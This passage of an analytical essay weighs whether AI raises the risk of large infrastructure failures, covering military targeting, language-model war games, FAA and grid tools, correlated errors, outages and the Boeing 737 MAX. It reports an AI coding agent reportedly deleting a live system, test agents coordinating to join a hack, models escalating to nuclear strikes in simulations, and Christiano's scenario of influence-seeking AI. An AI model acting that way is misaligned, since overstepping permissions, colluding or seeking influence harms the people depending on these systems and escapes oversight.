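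AI already plays a larger part in choosing conventional targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although checks had found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to verify every target. If the magazine's figures are right, the system wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list. Repeated targeting errors could therefore kill thousands of people over weeks or months.

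The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every shot.

### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five language models run eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose the most violent actions, but it would not be a sensible choice for a real adviser. The study had no human players for comparison.

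In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and the results depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the discussion.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. However, 21 games is a small sample, the rules included nuclear weapons in a graded list of options, and no humans played under the same rules.

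These experiments mainly test how models behave once a crisis has begun, whereas Petrov had to decide whether a warning was real. A test closer to his situation would give experienced officers a mix of real and false warnings, with and without an AI system's assessment, and record how often they rejected the false ones in the few minutes they would have.

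## Does AI make a very large failure more likely?

The relays and alarms involved in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 followed rules that engineers had written. Modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour from data instead, so it can be hard to work out afterwards why a system acted as it did. How much this adds to the danger depends on what operators let AI do.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that analyses information and makes recommendations from AI that carries out its own decisions without anyone's approval. Only the second is automated control. But the paper warns that people may approve whatever the AI suggests without using their own judgment, and then its advice works much like control.

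### What AI controls in late 2026

American air traffic control uses AI for advice. The FAA began using its scheduling tool SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that the agency extended it to all 22 high-altitude control centres on 10 November. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where congestion will occur. FAA specialists study the results and send suggested schedule changes to a national command centre, which passes them to local facilities, where managers can accept or reject them. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, and the FAA says SMART cannot take control of an aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

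In its first seven weeks SMART helped reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, so losing it would have made little difference. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART also has no connection to the two main systems controllers use to track aircraft. How well it works is less clear. More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation and training, and the FAA's November announcement did not address those questions. KRCU's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the controllers' union had no part in designing or testing the tool.

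RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that AI is used on electricity grids to monitor transmission lines, help isolate faults and forecast supply and demand. Isolating a fault can mean acting directly on the grid, but most of the other uses are advisory. The trade magazine POWER cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives at utilities, oil and gas companies and renewable energy firms. In that survey, 96 per cent called AI a strategic focus, but 42 per cent were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it. More ambitious tools are still being tested. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes a US government laboratory's trials of systems that would advise grid operators during storms and other emergencies.

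AI acts more directly on the customer's side of the meter. Some software adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, and some delays a washing machine until electricity is cheaper. A mistake in one building hardly affects the grid, but thousands of buildings with the same software could change their demand at once, as data centres in Virginia did in July 2024.

Conventional controllers still run most water pumps and valves. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in other countries, advised operators of industrial equipment that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. There seems to be no public register of water utilities that let AI operate their pumps. In hospitals, AI mostly helps doctors read scans or warns staff when a patient may be getting worse. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose themselves, but each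 pump treats one patient.

Driverless taxis act without human approval, and so do some of the AI agents that software engineers use to change live computer systems. Cloud computing companies use such agents, and many hospitals, airlines and government offices depend on those companies.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. It predicts that AI will gradually displace workers, leaving people fewer chances to intervene. The paper may well be right about the direction. But on the public evidence, turning off all AI in late 2026 would probably not stop electricity, water or flights. By the definition of over-automation, then, AI has not yet added much to the dependence that conventional automation had already created in these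 services.

The public evidence may be missing a good deal. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Staff may also use chatbots for troubleshooting without telling anyone, which *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow AI. New York is auditing its utilities' use of AI and cites their "growing dependency" as a risk, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

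### How many errors get past people?

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula that separates the chance of a failure from the chance that it does harm. The expected loss from one decision is

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H)

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A, which runs from 0 to 1. E(S | H) is the average severity of the harm. If every faulty output that someone carries out does harm, P(H | F, A) is the chance that nobody stops the output in time.

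The automation score, A, is the highest of three scores for who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override it, and how long they take to detect a failure. A system that asks for human approval can therefore still count as fully automated if people have no way of spotting its errors.

Suppose an AI system makes 10 errors a day. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of them, 1 gets through. If the reviewers come to trust the system and catch only 20 per cent, 8 get through. A better model might make only 5 errors a day, but 4 would still get through, which is more than with the worse model and alert reviewers. To get back to 1, the model would have to make only 1.25 errors a day. A catch rate of 20 per cent is pessimistic but not absurd, since people in the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues followed most of the wrong instructions they received.

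The formula is useful for organising the problem, but Srivastava and Sah have not tested it on data. Their main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure does harm, and calculate that each software release had about a 98 per cent chance of failing. This treats the loss on one day as the average loss over many days. A firm whose releases failed one time in a thousand would have lost just as much on the day one failed.

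Srivastava and Sah also argue that companies spend too much on making models accurate and too little on oversight, but their own numbers don't show this. In the Knight Capital example, better oversight cuts the expected loss by 83 per cent and better testing cuts it by 90 per cent, and they chose the inputs for both. They acknowledge that a firm may test less carefully because it has automated more. The first two terms would then rise together.

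The risk of a very large failure also depends on whether systems fail together, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 towns use AI to run their water supply, and each town's system fails one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one town loses its water on a typical day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly 1 in 9 million. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, all 1,000 towns lose their water together one day in a thousand. Both cases average one failure a day, but repair crews could cope only with the first.

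### Correlated automation failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the society-wide version of this problem in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In his account, people hand more and more work to automated systems until society could not recover if many of them went wrong together. He thought a catastrophe would probably begin during a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong in response, which would make the shock worse and push other systems into conditions they could not handle.

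The failure in his scenario is only partly an accident. Some of the systems have learnt to seek influence, and they behave well only while doing so gains them more influence. These systems would have less reason to cooperate once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have an incentive to police each other. He compared them to world leaders. Society might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely, because the leaders would need some way to coordinate and to trust one another afterwards.

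Similar AI systems may not need to coordinate to act alike, because copies of a model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, whereas world leaders differ a good deal. Systems with little influence also have less to lose. There is also some evidence that AI agents can coordinate. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how AI would behave in a power station.

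Ngo's objection does not apply to ordinary accidents, because a faulty controller doesn't weigh what it stands to lose. An accidental correlated failure requires only that many systems fail under the same conditions and that people can't take over the systems' work.

A small failure of automated control happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they can go. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some cars stood in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars had still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Stopping was a safe state for the cars, and the harm was mostly congestion. But the incident fits part of Christiano's description, because the failure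 of one service overloaded the human back-up for another.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy used Perrow's theory to raise a similar worry. They argued that AI systems are already highly complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, so a normal accident will eventually happen. Their point about complexity is persuasive, but coupling depends more on how people install the system. SMART, for example, is loosely coupled to the aircraft because managers can reject its suggestions and controllers can carry on without it. Their argument, like Perrow's, also doesn't imply that the eventual accident will be large.

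### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If two utilities use the same AI model, a flaw in it affects both. Thapa and colleagues point out that shared models, data and update channels can create common-mode risks between otherwise unrelated organisations. In one of their scenarios, an attacker corrupts information in the manuals and incident reports that a grid company's AI assistant looks up. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same bad information. An honest mistake in a manual could have the same effect.

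Hospitals already share models. The software company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic disputed the result, saying that hospitals need to tune the tool before using it. The tool gave advice, and doctors could still recognise sepsis without it, so a missed case did not necessarily lead to harm.

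Buying models from different companies protects less against shared mistakes than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Using a different measure, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

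These results matter most where one AI system checks another, because the checker may accept the same errors it would have made itself. But giving the same wrong answers to exam questions does not show that two systems would fail at the same time in a control room. Engineers use a number called beta for the fraction of failures that generators or valves share. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction for AI controllers in real infrastructure.

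People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification, then ran a million test inputs through every version. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than would be expected if the failures were independent. The operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had learnt the same rule about the pressuriser, and they too made the same mistake. AI increases the scale of this problem, because a flaw in a single model can be repeated in millions of places, while training can give the same bad habit to a few thousand operators.

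### When algorithms react to each other

Automated systems can also cause a failure together even when none of them is broken. The best-documented case is the flash crash in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. The two federal market regulators reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

At 2.32 p.m. a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the US stock market. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more.

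At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. The disturbance had already spread to individual shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to reasonable levels by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The futures exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on the large sale, and American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. Still, it is well established that automated traders reacting to one another made prices swing further. Their programs followed fairly simple rules, so the case doesn't show that learning systems are worse. Market failures are also unusually easy to correct, because an exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, while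 a grid operator can't pause the demand for electricity for five seconds or undo a blackout.

The closest evidence for electricity comes from a working paper, described by RAND, in which researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid and gave AI to more and more of its operators. The grid as a whole began to perform worse. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and operators without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected ones. If this happens on real grids, the danger may be greatest during the years when only some operators have AI. A simulation cannot show whether real operators would adapt by talking to their neighbours or agreeing on limits.

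### Could an infrastructure failure become permanent?

Blackouts so far have ended because people repaired the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what would have to go wrong for an AI-related disaster to have no recovery. They include dependence on critical infrastructure among the possible pathways, and set out a typical sequence:

1. An AI system contributes to a hazard.
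2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation.
6. Attempts to preserve or restore what people need also fail.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

A permanent loss could mean human extinction, a collapse that civilisation can't recover from, or people losing any real influence over the future. People could lose that influence gradually, without a disaster.

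Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate how likely any of this is. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, and that showing AI could cause severe disruption is much weaker than showing it could end humanity. People live in many places under different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. No known infrastructure failure comes close to meeting this sensible standard, not even the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was over by the next morning.

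AI could make the later steps more likely by becoming necessary for repairs. Pendleton and colleagues note that infrastructure increasingly depends on AI, while AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on an AI system in a distant data centre to restart the grid, it would have to finish before the data centre's generators ran out of fuel, or know how to restart the grid without the AI. No grid operator is publicly known to be in this position, and an operator could avoid it by keeping a restart plan that works without AI. Even without such a plan, the outage would probably be very long but far from permanent.

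### How AI could make large failures less likely

Faster detection could have prevented some past disasters. In Ohio in 2003, software that compared the state of the grid with what the alarms reported might have alerted operators while they could still contain the emergency. A much simpler check that the alarm program was still running would also have helped, so this is an argument for better monitoring more than for AI.

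AI may be more distinctive in planning. In POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory says that grid operators study only a handful of scenarios when there could be billions. His group trains models on voltage, power and frequency data, and he claims that they run some studies up to a thousand times faster. The usual security standard covers only the loss of a single component, which was not enough in Spain and Portugal. Checking many more combinations of losses might reveal dangerous ones in advance. But a model trained on normal conditions may be least reliable in unusual ones, so engineers would still need to check its results with slower methods.

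RAND researchers also modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe. AI that managed heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. AI that moved demand to other times of day improved reserves but hardly changed prices, while AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Larger reserves would make a blackout less likely if grid companies kept them, but the companies might instead use the spare capacity to serve more customers, as they tend to do in the model by Carreras and colleagues.

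AI can also find old flaws in software before they cause trouble. A tool that spotted the mismatch in CrowdStrike's software early could have prevented millions of computers from failing. The repair must also be safe, which is the issue in dispute over the November 2026 outages.

On this evidence, AI could plausibly reduce the number of ordinary failures while making a widespread one more likely. We don't know which effect will be larger. That probably depends less on the models' accuracy than on whether operators keep spare capacity, independent systems, and staff who can work without AI.

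### Outages blamed on AI

In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and no second person had to approve the change.

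Amazon blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and says the same failure could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the failure affected one service in one region and prompted no customer inquiries. It also says the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business is entirely false. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence in a statement quoted by The Decoder.

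The two accounts of the December failure are largely compatible. Amazon accepts that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, so that cause is established. It does not deny that an AI tool was involved, but the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment depends on unnamed sources. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, a bad choice by the agent would be the failure, and the loose permissions would be the reason it did harm. Amazon's remedy, a mandatory second review before changes to live systems, addresses the permissions.

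Conventional automation caused a far larger Amazon outage two months earlier. According to the company, two automated processes that updated a database service's address interfered with each other and left it blank. Engineers had to correct the address by hand, and it took most of a day for all the affected services to recover.

After the outages of November 2026, Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, relayed New York Times reporting that AI is finding old software flaws so quickly that companies are rushing out patches without the usual testing. Barmann connects this to failures at Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and JPMorganChase, but does not identify a patch that caused any of them. The nationwide ground stop on 13 November had a different cause, a newly installed network device.

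Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described the same pressure. He said at a conference that companies used to have time to test a security patch but must now deploy it at once because attackers exploit flaws so fast, according to NDTV Profit's *Satya Nadella Calls Microsoft Outage Result Of 'Perfect Storm' Of Events*. He told CNBC that finding and patching more bugs "creates instability", according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft could have prevented global Outlook outage*.

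Microsoft's own outage does not fit this explanation well. Its email service failed worldwide for almost 24 hours from 12 November. According to the company's account in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the defect came from a fix to the servers that direct network traffic. Microsoft had introduced the fix in July, spread it gradually over several weeks and seen no trouble for more than three months. The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the company had focused its load tests on machines with fewer.

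Two other conditions then exposed the defect. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging service, moved to the same servers as part of normal operations. Nearly 14 per cent of the servers' capacity was also out of service for an unrelated reason. As some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded those too. A mechanism meant to contain the failure did not work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). At the peak, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

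The outage was a cascade made worse by a common-mode flaw, and it resembles the accidents Perrow described more than it resembles a failure of AI. Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI", according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The company sells AI and has an interest in saying that AI was not involved, but its account is detailed, and Nadella conceded that Microsoft should have found the defect in testing and been able to keep the outage from becoming global.

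The same outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some cancelled operations or went back to paper records, and the outage also disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. An email failure can therefore disrupt patients' care within hours, even when ventilators keep working.

Nadella's warning about hurried patches may still prove right. If it does, outages should be more common in the days after emergency patches than after ordinary ones, and the difference should have grown since AI tools began finding large numbers of flaws. Companies have the records needed to check this, but none seems to have published the comparison.

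## Do industries change their practice after accidents?

An industry has learnt from an accident if accidents of that kind become measurably rarer, or if a design or rule changes and stays changed. A published report isn't enough, because a company can accept all its findings and change nothing. Part of the claim about over-automated societies is that they fail to correct a dangerous design in time, so how often industries learn from accidents affects how plausible the claim is.

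Statistical studies suggest that industries differ a good deal in how much they improve after accidents. Airlines and rocket operators improved after failures. Nuclear operators had fewer accidents over time, though perhaps not smaller ones. Large North American blackouts did not become rarer between 1984 and 2006.

### Airlines and rockets

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared each airline's yearly rate of these events per 100,000 departures with its events in the previous three years, giving recent ones more weight.

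They mainly wanted to know whether an airline learns more when its accidents have varied causes. They sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety as

D = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot's error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot's error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

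Airlines with more past events later had slightly lower event rates. The variety of causes within events made a larger difference. An increase of one standard deviation in this variety lowered the later rate by about 0.9 per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

An airline executive described two failures at his company within a year. A pilot had an accident after taking off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers, so both engines lost oil in flight. Because the two cases looked so different, the airline searched for a common cause instead of just blaming the pilot and the crew. It found that its own emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

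Some of the improvement may be luck, since an airline that has just had an unusually bad run will tend to do better anyway. Luck explains the effect of variety less easily, but that effect appeared mainly in airlines with few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets improved with the experience of the whole industry instead.

According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined more than 4,600 rocket launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Using a statistical model, Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learnt from a failure but only 34 per cent of what they had learnt from a success. At those rates, half the knowledge would be gone about six years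 after a failure and about eight months after a success.

Madsen and Desai found that organisations learnt little from near misses. When the space shuttle Atlantis launched in October 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Three months later, foam broke off again and hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which disintegrated on its return, killing all seven people aboard. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

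About one rocket launch in eleven failed over the period, so operators had many failures to learn from, and most of the rockets carried no people. A city can't learn to run its water supply through repeated failures, because its residents depend on the water.

### Reactors and blackouts

After the Fukushima disaster, Rose and Sweeting (2016) asked in *How safe is nuclear power?* whether the accident rate at nuclear power stations had fallen as operators gained experience. They had to rely on two lists compiled by outsiders, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical list of accidents. One list, from *The Guardian*, included 16 relevant events, and the other, by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, included 94.

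They set out the method in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*. In its simplest form, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year after the world's reactors have run for N years in total is

a × e^(−kN)

A k of zero means the industry is not learning. With the newspaper's list, k was not clearly different from zero, and the accident rate stayed at about one per 1,000 reactor-years. With Sovacool's list, the rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Even that is slow progress, since total operating experience grew about 150-fold over the same period.

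The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper's list has only sixteen events, too few to rule out the improvement that Sovacool's longer list shows. In units of one per 100,000 reactor-years, the newspaper's list gives k as 1.6 with a standard error of 5.5, and Sovacool's gives 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. Sovacool's list has a problem too, because 54 of its 94 events happened in the United States, where the rate in other countries would predict about 15. Either American reactors had far more accidents or Americans recorded them better.

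Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette later compiled a larger list of 216 events from 1952 to 2014, including accidents at fuel plants and waste stores (*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, 2016). They measured each event by its cost, including a dollar value for each death, and concentrated on the 104 that cost at least $20 million. The rate of these events fell substantially from the 1960s, dropped again after Chernobyl and then levelled off at around 3 per 1,000 reactors a year.

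The cost of the worst accidents did not fall. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an earlier version with 174 events, found that the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, but that the distribution had a much heavier tail. The tail followed a power law with an α of about 0.55, so an accident ten times as costly was only about 3.5 times as rare. Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84 per cent of all the damage in the larger list.

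Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety measures may have suppressed moderate accidents while making extreme ones larger. That would support the idea that automatic protection leaves societies with rare catastrophes, but two disasters are weak evidence. The median accident size could also have fallen because operators began reporting more small events after 1979. Much of Fukushima's cost came from a tsunami and a large evacuation, so it is a poor measure of whether operators had learnt to run reactors.

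In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found that blackouts of at least 300 megawatts did not become less frequent from 1984 to 2006, a period when utilities installed a great deal of new monitoring and control equipment. They used reports filed by utilities, merged those that described the same event, and adjusted blackout sizes for growth in demand. They also excluded blackouts caused by hurricanes, ice storms, tornadoes and earthquakes, which could have distorted the trend. Some of their tests showed a rise in frequency, but they were reluctant to accept it because reporting had changed.

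### Why do the results differ?

Whether a fall in accidents shows that an industry has improved depends partly on how many accidents there were. Suppose an industry can expect four disasters every twenty years and changes nothing. It still has about a 24 per cent chance of having two or fewer in the next twenty, so a drop from four to two is weak evidence of improvement. An industry that expects 400 minor accidents and has 200 has almost certainly improved. Core meltdowns in power reactors are like the few disasters in the first example, with four in nearly 15,000 reactor-years by Rose and Sweeting's count, while airline incidents are like the many minor accidents in the second.

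This can't explain the result for blackouts, since North America had about a dozen large ones a year. The quality of investigations may explain part of it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American airliner accidents independently of the airlines and publishes what it finds. Hines and colleagues often could not tell from a utility's report how a blackout had spread. If the report doesn't include the sequence of failures, other utilities can learn little from it.

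Exposure to risk also changed. Counting accidents per departure accounts for the growth of flying, and adjusting blackouts for demand does something similar, but neither measures how close to its limits a system is running. From the 1990s, market reform increased long-distance electricity trade across lines that utilities had built mainly to serve their own customers. The IEA, which advises governments on energy, argued that operating rules had not kept up with this change despite considerable work since the blackouts of 2003. Utilities may have been learning while the grid became harder to run, in which case the two effects would cancel out in the blackout totals.

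The blackout data also end too early to judge the main American reform, which made reliability standards, including one on trimming trees near power lines, mandatory in 2007. For more than three decades after its formation in 1968, NERC could issue standards but could not fine a utility that ignored them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the best record of learning from accidents, but two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart because of the same software.

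Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient version of the Airbus A320. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wing and tended to push the nose higher when it was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. The similarity mattered commercially because it let airlines move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

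MCAS worked as follows:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. There were two vanes, but MCAS read only one on any given flight.
2. If the angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the horizontal part of the tail for up to about ten seconds, pushing the nose down.
3. Pilots could stop it by pressing a switch on the control column that turned the tail back.
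4. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again if the vane still showed a high angle.

With a faulty vane, the cycle could repeat until the aircraft hit the ground. Two full activations could take the tail close to its limit if nobody corrected them.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Boeing expanded MCAS's authority during development and judged each change acceptable. The first version could turn the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only if a second kind of sensor also showed an unusual manoeuvre. The final version could turn it by 2.5 degrees based on a reading from one vane. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the FAA did much of the safety analysis, and the FAA agreed that the pilots' manual need not describe MCAS.

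On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX with a badly calibrated vane flew from Bali to Jakarta. MCAS kept pushing the nose down. With help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and flew on by hand. Their written report left out the most important symptoms and how they had dealt with them. The next morning, another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The captain corrected the tail more than twenty times, then handed over to the first officer, who corrected it less. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

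Boeing and the FAA suspected MCAS within days. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to respond by using an existing procedure and switching off the motor. The order did not mention MCAS, and many pilots first heard of it from a message Boeing sent to airlines a few days later. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, but in a simulator test in 2012 one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had judged the result catastrophic.

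The aircraft kept flying because Boeing and the FAA expected pilots to cope while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If each aircraft flew for 25 years, the estimate works out at one crash per

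4,800 × 25 / 15 = 8,000 aircraft-years

The existing fleet was small and would fly only about 110 aircraft-years over the next four months or so. On this estimate, the chance of another crash in that time was between one and two per cent.

There was little evidence for the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would handle the fault successfully. It had occurred on two known flights, one of which crashed and the other of which had an extra pilot to help. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, so these flights were not a fair test of whether the instructions would work.

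On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the motor, as instructed. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail with the hand wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. The two crashes killed 346 people in all.

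China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after that. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March.

### What changed after the MAX

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for twenty months. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator. In the five years after its return, the MAX had no fatal crashes.

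The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about software that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who certify aircraft on its behalf, and it can fine a company whose managers pressure them. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners needed a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the Boeing 737 MAX missed the deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

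On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the cabin wall of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated problems in Boeing's paperwork. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some final safety sign-offs, with company and government inspectors taking alternate weeks, and in October it raised the production limit to 42.

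Boeing and the FAA learnt from the 737 MAX crashes, if learning means making a lasting change in design. The fault in MCAS is gone, and a similar one would be harder to hide. But the bolts missing from the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in 2024 suggest that Boeing did not apply what it learnt about software to its factory, where it was also under pressure to deliver quickly.

### A faster correction at Airbus

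On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. It landed in Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense radiation from the sun could corrupt data in a computer that controls the aircraft's pitch and roll, and that a recent version of its software was vulnerable. (Some researchers doubted that the sun was to blame, because it was not unusually active that day.)

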